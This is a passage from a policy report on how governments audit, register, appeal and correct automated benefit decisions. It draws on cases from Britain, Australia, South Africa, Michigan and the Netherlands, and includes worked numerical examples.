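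The monitoring body in the bottom row is the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain. It looked into claims that the advances model disadvantaged some nationalities, and DWP let it see classified material. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA accepted DWP's assurance that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" and closed the matter in August.

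That assurance does not rule out a disparity, because a model can refer one nationality more often without using nationality, as Amsterdam found. DWP's own analysis had put the ratio for non-UK nationals at 2.27. That ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so EU citizens may fare better than other foreigners, but the IMA published no figure for them.

Auditors also differ in what they can do with a finding. A data regulator can impose a fine, but an ombudsman can usually only make recommendations, which is why Australia's health department could just "note" the proposal to let officials override its aged care tool. An audit office reports to a parliament that can call officials in for questioning, which had some effect in Britain. DWP refused to publish its first fairness analysis, from early 2024. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee recommended that DWP share the results. DWP briefed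 members privately in June and published its next analysis in July.

However, an auditor's repeated objections do not always lead to change. Since 2018–19 the auditor has objected that DWP blames claimants for some errors about income from other benefits, although DWP's own records show what those benefits are. DWP has not changed how it classifies these errors, and it overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to take such income into account.

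### Public registers

A register is a public list of the algorithms that agencies use. Britain's has been mandatory for government departments since February 2024, under government policy, not by law. In early 2026 it held 125 entries, all but nine dated 2025 or later. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that only 11 of the 125 mentioned fraud, and that the ministry in charge knew the list was incomplete.

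DWP added the advances model in December 2025. The entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states the model's purpose, its type of output and how caseworkers use it. It also states that claimants appeal in the ordinary way, with no separate process for the model. DWP withheld 17 fields, including how often it uses the model, how much data it trained the model on and how it cleaned the data.

A register entry like this is useful mainly for telling people that a system exists so they can start asking questions, but it does not help them judge whether the system is accurate. The Dutch register described OxRec's risk categories correctly while the software was putting people in the wrong ones. Registers could be more useful if each entry had to give the number of cases scored and flagged, the precision, the date of the last test against a random sample, and the name of whoever checked it.

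### Secrecy against fraud

DWP withheld the 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. Officials told the NAO that it is sometimes hard to be transparent without helping fraudsters get around the controls. The concern is valid for advances, because fraudsters invent their circumstances and could choose different answers if they knew which ones raise a score.

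The French family benefit agency publishes the weights of its model. This is easier for it because it is mostly looking for mistakes in the files of real households, and a family can't easily change facts such as having a grown child at home to avoid being flagged. An agency that faces organised fraud has a better case for hiding its variables and threshold.

It is much harder to see how a fraudster could use the other information DWP withheld. Nobody can lower their score by learning how many requests the model flagged last year, or how many records it was trained on. An agency should publish each item unless an applicant who knew it could change an answer and escape a check. By that test, DWP could release the number of referrals, the refusal rates for referred and control cases, and the results for each group, while keeping the list of variables secret.

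Someone independent should still examine whatever stays secret, and private briefings have not been a good substitute. Members of the parliamentary committee and the IMA both saw material that the public could not, but outsiders learned little as a result. A confidential audit would be more useful if the auditor ran its own tests and published the figures without disclosing the variables.

The law should also let people dispute an agency's decision to withhold information. Selman notes that people who are refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain, but the register uses the same exemptions without giving people a way to complain. She says departments therefore risk judging their own decisions.

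### Australia's missing audit body

To address these problems permanently, the Robodebt Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a new or existing body with the power to audit them. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. A year later the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper on the framework. By late 2026 neither the framework nor the audit body existed.

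A narrower change, an amendment to the Privacy Act, has become law. From 10 December 2026 it requires organisations, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computers make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. People will be able to learn that an agency uses automation, but the policies will not explain individual decisions, and the amendment does not require anyone to test the software.

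In 2026 a member of parliament introduced a private member's bill that took up the Commission's calls. Such bills, which individual members introduce rather than the government, rarely become law in Australia without government support.

Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman has been doing part of the proposed body's work by investigating the compliance framework, visa cancellations and aged care assessments. The Commission's wording would allow the government to expand the Ombudsman's role instead of creating a new office. The Ombudsman would then need enough technical staff to rerun an agency's calculations, and a duty to inspect systems before anyone complains.

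## Handling appeals and reopening the cases of people who did not appeal

Until an inspector has that duty, agencies will learn about many of their mistakes from people who appeal. Few people appeal, and those who do may have unusually good cases.

### How many people appeal

Few people in Michigan appealed the MiDAS fraud findings, although the penalty could be four times the debt. Appeal figures from other countries are harder to compare because agencies count different things.

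| Decisions | Challenges | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, automated fraud findings | About 7% of findings | Judges upheld 8% of the misrepresentation findings they heard, according to a 2016 state audit |
| Australia, home care assessments, 2025–26 | Under 1% of assessments | Reviewers changed 59% of the results they ruled on |
| South Africa, monthly grant refusals, 2023–24 | Roughly 10–15% of refusals | About 98% of appeals failed |

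The South African share is an estimate. The agency decides each claim again every month, and in the months with published figures it refused between 5.7 and 8.5 million people. At that rate, it would issue 68 to 102 million refusals a year, compared with about 10 million appeals.

People also drop out between stages. According to the Scottish Government, people asked for 36,020 benefit decisions to be looked at again in 2024–25 and made 6,865 appeals, or 19 appeals for every 100 requests. Some people won at the first stage and had no reason to appeal, but others may have given up. These figures cover benefit decisions in general, not just automated ones.

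### What a success rate can show

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 280 people appeal and 200 of them win. The success rate is 71% and the take-up is 2.8%. If the tribunal is always right, all of these situations would produce the same figures:

| Invented situation | Wrong refusals | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Correctly refused people who appeal | Wrong refusals that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
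| Few errors | 200 | 200 (100%) | 80 (0.8%) | 0 |
| More errors | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 80 (1%) | 1,800 |
| Very many errors | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 80 (1.6%) | 4,800 |

The success rate is

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × c)

where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and c is the share of correctly refused people who appeal. It equals the error rate only if a and c are the same. If people with good cases are more likely to appeal, it is higher than the error rate.

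The appeals prove only that at least 200 refusals were wrong. The top row is correct only if every wrongly refused person appealed, which is very unlikely if the notices are as poor as Dana's. So when few people appeal but a high share of them succeed, there is good reason to look for errors among the people who did not appeal.

Michigan's agency eventually did this when it reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but an agency can estimate how many decisions were wrong much sooner from a random sample. If reviewers draw 400 of the 9,720 refusals that nobody appealed and find that 60 are wrong, the agency probably still owes money to between 1,100 and 1,800 people.

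### South Africa's appeals on the same records

A low success rate for appeals can also be misleading if the appeal process cannot find the error. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults under 60 with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020 and has required online applications since 2022. Each month, software checks every applicant against government databases and uses bank data to see how much money came into the applicant's account. Anyone who received more than R624 is refused.

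Applicants have 90 days to appeal, also online. Regulation 6(c) barred them from submitting anything they had not provided when they applied, and the application form had no space for an explanation. Officially, an independent tribunal decides the appeals, but *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) concluded that in practice the appeal repeats the automated bank check.

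One survey respondent said that their mother sews clothes for church members and sometimes receives the payments in the respondent's bank account. Suppose the mother's customers pay R500 into the account in a month when a friend also sends R200. The software counts R700 and refuses the grant, although only R200 was for the applicant. On appeal, the software reads the same account and counts R700 again. A message from the customers would show that the R500 was for the mother, but the rules do not allow the applicant to send it.

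From June to October 2022, people lodged between 0.5 million and 1.5 million appeals a month against refusals based on income, and every one failed. In 2023–24 the department rejected 98% of about 10 million appeals of all kinds. The George Herald (2024) also reported that the department had approved about 112,000, which is closer to 1% of the total than to the 2% suggested by the rejection rate.

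The department presented the low success rate as proof that its checks worked, which would be right if nearly everyone who appealed was ineligible. But Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 people who were living in poverty and had gone without the grant in at least one of three months, and judged that on average 76% of them met the conditions each month. Only 32 of the 542 respondents who had appealed had ever won.

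The survey has weaknesses. The researchers chose people who were poor and excluded, so 76% is not the error rate for all refusals. Campaign groups helped distribute the online questionnaire, which may be why 84% of those who had applied had appealed. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which took the government to court over the grant. Even so, a 2% success rate would be reasonable only if the survey were very badly wrong.

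The government also had a financial reason to keep the appeal narrow. During the survey period it had budgeted for 8.5 million recipients, while outside estimates put the number of eligible people at about 16 million or more. If the appeals had worked properly, the grant could have exceeded its budget.

### The High Court ruling and the state's appeal

In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (High Court of South Africa, 2025). The judge struck down the online-only application, the database checks and the bank checks. The judge also removed the bar on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from regulation 6(c), so that people who appeal "may" submit new information. The ruling defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes a one-off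 gift or money held for someone else.

The state had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The National Treasury argued that the automated checks could stay because a wider appeal would correct their mistakes. Twala disagreed, partly because applicants would wait too long for the appeal. That reasoning matters for any agency that defends an inaccurate model by pointing to the right of appeal, because a correct decision several months later is of limited help to someone who needs the money for food this month.

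The Department of Social Development announced in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* that it was appealing against the High Court's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons's *South Africa* (2026) reports that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access, and that the Treasury warned the order could cost up to R139 billion a year. The appeal court had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028.

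Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the claimants told the appeal judges that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. The 33% figure is similar to estimates from 2021, when databases were the main test of eligibility. The agency has since said that it updates the databases more often, so the current rate may be lower. But the High Court recorded that both sides accepted the databases were unreliable.

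In March, the Institute for Economic Justice objected that the government's latest draft rules still left the limits on appeal evidence in place (*Draft amendments to the Social Relief of Distress grant regulations*, 2026). In June, it accused the Treasury of using budget conditions to push the agency into applying similar checks to other grants (*SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August*, 2026).

Even if the High Court's order stands, it mainly helps future applicants. It does not require the agency to reopen the millions of refusals it made under the unlawful checks.

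The checks that the court struck down follow written rules, but the agency also gives applicants a fraud risk score. Applicants with high scores are generally marked "referred" and wait for a further check, often by facial recognition. In the survey, 12% of the people whose approved payments were still pending gave this as the reason. The agency had not refused them the grant, so it is unclear what they could have appealed. An agency that lets a model delay payments should treat a delay beyond a fixed period, such as ten days, as a refusal that the person can appeal.

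### The Robodebt rulings that changed nothing

Robodebt shows that a tribunal can reach the right answer without stopping an unlawful scheme. Australians could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could consider new evidence and replace the department's decision. The tribunal heard social security cases at two levels. It held first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions from them.

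From 2017 some first-level members, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department could have appealed to the second level, where a decision would have been public, but chose not to. It accepted each ruling for the person who had appealed and kept using averaging against everyone else. First-level rulings were not public, so other recipients and their lawyers could not cite them.

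The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. In its order, the court described the finding that she owed a debt as irrational, because the department had no evidence that could support it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) calls the episode "an almost total breakdown of the institutional checks and balances".

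The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal on 14 October 2024. Its members must identify and report systemic problems in government decisions, and it publishes its significant decisions, according to the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. If these rules had applied during Robodebt, the first member to reject averaging would have had to report it as a systemic problem, and lawyers could have learned what to argue from a published ruling.

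The reform does not guarantee that an agency will act on a report, and it depends on members noticing a pattern. If 100 members share 500 appeals about the same faulty rule, each sees five on average, mixed with hundreds of other appeals. The tribunal could solve this by recording which rule or model version produced each decision and counting the results for each. Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual mistakes but has neglected measures against systemic harm.

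A further rule should require an agency to either appeal publicly or stop using a method for everyone within a short period, say 30 days, after a tribunal finds the method unlawful. This would have made the early rulings much harder to hide.

### Which appeal arrangements the evidence supports

The evidence most clearly supports appeals to a new decision-maker who can consider new evidence. South African applicants had neither in practice, and almost all of them lost their appeals. In Michigan, where judges could hear from the claimant, few fraud findings survived. The two programmes differ in many other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the South African design could not have corrected the error in the sewing example, even with honest reviewers. Reviewers also need authority over the method. Australia's home care reviewers can look at a case again, but that does not help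 someone whose needs the formula leaves out.

Good evidence also supports requiring the agency to prove a debt. Robodebt made recipients disprove alleged debts with old payslips. When Michigan stopped accepting averaged wages as proof, it had to withdraw nearly 5,000 fraud findings in one part of its review alone. Some of those people may have been overpaid, and the agency could not collect from them. The agency can reduce this loss by requesting the employer's records before it accuses anyone. For a new claim, though, the agency can reasonably ask applicants for facts that only they know.

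Continuing payments during an appeal protects people from losing money they need while they wait. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could end welfare payments. The later *Mathews* ruling did not require one before the government ended disability benefits. Stopping payments first left Mr D's family in Australia with no income for more than two months.

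Suppose 1,000 people appeal against a cut of €300 a month, a ruling takes four months, and 600 of them win. Paying everyone the €300 until the ruling costs €1.2 million, of which €720,000 is owed anyway and €480,000 goes to people who lose. If the agency stops the payments instead, the 600 people who win each wait for €1,200 they were owed. Faster rulings would reduce both the money paid to people who lose and the wait for people who win, but the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) shows that queues at British tribunals are growing. Continued payment might also encourage weak appeals, though the cases described here cannot show how many.

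Free legal help was decisive in Arkansas and Idaho, where the claimants' lawyers obtained the formulas and found faults that affected everyone. Carney, drawing on research by Maarten Bouwmeester, lists complex procedures and a lack of legal aid among the reasons safeguards have failed in several countries. But famous court victories are a biased sample, so they do not show how much an adviser improves an ordinary appeal. An agency could find out by offering an adviser to a random half of the people it refuses and comparing how many in each half appeal and win.

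A duty to correct similar cases probably helps the most people, because they do not have to do anything. If a court or tribunal only cancels one debt, the rule behind it stays in place for the other people it affects.

### Evaluation and hearings

Ho, Martin and colleagues argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* (2025) that continuous testing can protect people on a scale that individual cases cannot. They argue that modern benefits systems cannot depend on a few plaintiffs, such as those in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, to enforce fair procedure.

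Ho and colleagues start their legal argument from the *Mathews* test, which depends partly on the risk of error. An agency that has never measured its errors does not know that risk, whether officials or software make the decisions. They therefore argue that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. They also consider it likely to be "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to strike down unreasoned government action.

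Evaluation can also find errors that affect people who never receive a decision. Ho and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants with federal housing vouchers. A benefits chatbot could similarly tell eligible people not to apply, leaving them with no decision to appeal. Ho and colleagues tested chatbots that American states use for benefits. They also show that a large agency can evaluate the answers it gives the public, using the example of the US tax authority, which has long done so for its telephone help lines, including answers that staff give with machine assistance.

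An invented example shows how much each approach can correct. An agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 20,000 are wrong. One faulty rule causes 12,000 of these errors, and the other 8,000 are separate mistakes, such as a misread payslip. Of the people who received a wrong decision, 5% appeal, and 90% of those who appeal win.

| Arrangement | Errors from the rule corrected | Separate mistakes corrected | Total |
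|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Evaluation, followed by reopening every case under the rule | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| Both | 12,000 | 360 | 12,360 |
| Evaluation that the agency ignores, and no appeals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evaluation corrects far more errors here, but only if the agency acts on the results, which Robodebt's managers did not do after their pilots. The agency usually controls an evaluation, including what it measures and whether the results are published, but a person with a right to a hearing can force the agency to answer.

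Hearings can also show whether a particular refusal was wrong. A sample may show that 15% of refusals are wrong, but not whether the one under appeal is among them. The person appealing may know why the wage was late or whose money was in the account. For a learned model, the hearing also provides a correct label that the agency would not otherwise have.

Hearings can also prompt an evaluation, since judges' rulings gave an early warning of the errors that Michigan's review later counted.

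Ho and colleagues' argument is a persuasive reason to add evaluation to the procedures an agency must follow, but not to reduce hearings, which are the main way for people to expose an agency that neglects its testing.

### How to reopen cases

If a tribunal cancels Dana's debt and finds that the late-wage rule is unlawful, the agency should first stop applying the rule and stop collecting every debt that might depend on it. This includes collection through instalments, deductions from benefits and tax refunds, and private collectors. The agency should do this before it knows how many people are affected, because it can resume lawful collection later but cannot undo an eviction caused by collecting a debt.

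The agency then traces the cases. If it logged the version of the rules used for each decision, it can list every case it decided under versions 3.1 to 3.4 while the rule was in use. Without a log, it has to search for a pattern, such as an employer reporting an unusually low wage one month and a high one the next. The search should include people who paid without complaint, agreed to the debt, or had a claim refused under the rule, as well as the estates of people who have died.

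A search can miss cases, so the agency should also check by hand a random sample of 400 claims that the search did not select. If none of them are affected, the share of affected claims among all the unselected ones is probably below 0.75%. With 50,000 unselected claims, that could still mean up to about 375 people. If reviewers find any affected claims, the agency has to widen the search.

Next, the agency notifies people. The letter should state what went wrong, how much the agency owes, and that the person does not need to prove anything. Many will have moved, so the agency should also use current tax and benefit records, text messages and advice organisations to reach them. It should not cancel the money it owes someone because they have lost access to a phone. Since April 2024, South Africa's grant agency has been able to cancel past payments to people it considers untraceable after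 90 days. In the survey by Howson and colleagues, people reported that between 8% and 14% of their approved grants each month had been cancelled.

To repay people, the agency recalculates each decision under the correct rule, refunds the difference with interest, and checks that the money has arrived. If it cannot reconstruct a case because it lost the records, it should decide in the person's favour. It also has to correct wrong information it gave to others, such as a fraud marker sent to another agency.

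Compensation covers harm that a refund does not, such as loan interest, lost housing or illness. If the agency pays everyone affected a fixed amount and lets them claim more, most people will not have to gather evidence of their losses. Australia required such evidence after it unlawfully cancelled people's benefits. The agency can set the fixed amount by investigating the losses of a sample of affected people in detail.

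Reopening cases is harder when the fault is in a learned model. The agency needs the stored inputs and the old model version. It can then run a corrected model on the same inputs and list which of the flagged people it would not have flagged. Some of them will have been overpaid, and officials will have calculated the overpayment lawfully, so the debt may stand even though the selection was faulty. Others will have waited weeks for money or lost it because they could not find a document. The agency should compensate people for the delay and review every reduction based on missing paperwork. If the model was meant to find underpayments, the agency also has to identify the people it wrongly overlooked. Without the stored inputs, the agency can only recheck everyone the model flagged.

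### Repayment in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

The three best-known repayment efforts found people in different ways:

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan's MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the government found people | Searched its own records for averaged debts | Asked parents to register | Reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed |
| People or decisions covered | 794,000 debts, 526,000 people | Nearly 70,000 parents registered, and the government had accepted about 40,000 as victims by 2025 | 62,784 findings, 43,928 of them reversed |
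| When the unlawful method ended | 2019 | 2019 | 2015 |
| When payments followed | Refunds from 2020, a further settlement in 2025 | From 2020, with cases still open in 2025 | Refunds by 2017, a damages settlement in 2022 |
| Money | A$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts | Several billion euros | $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement |

Carney puts the debts that Australia repaid or wrote off at A$1.751 billion. The government had collected and later refunded A$746 million of this, and people had never paid the remaining A$1 billion or so. The 2025 settlement cost another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. According to a government update, the scheme had cost more than half a billion dollars before that settlement, not counting refunds, although its designers had promised that it would save A$4.7 billion.

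Australia could refund people quickly because it could identify from its records which debts were based on averaging. Most people did not have to show that their debt was wrong. Compensation for the distress took much longer and required two rounds of a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group.

The Dutch government faced a harder task, because parents had lost homes, jobs and relationships as well as money. In December 2020 it promised at least €30,000 to each parent it accepted as a victim, or about €1.2 billion for 40,000 parents. The flat payment was meant to be fast, but officials first had to decide who qualified, and parents with larger losses needed a further assessment, which took years for many. The flat amount was generous to a parent who had lost a few hundred euros but much too small for one who had lost a house. Parents also had to register, so the scheme could miss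 those who no longer trusted the government enough to apply.

Michigan finished its review two years after it stopped the automatic findings, which was quick by comparison. But it refunded only what it had taken, an average of about $470 for each reversed finding, with individual amounts ranging from nothing to thousands of dollars. People who had gone bankrupt or lost a home had to sue for compensation. The state argued that they could not claim damages from it, and the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument only in 2022, seven years after the automatic findings ended.
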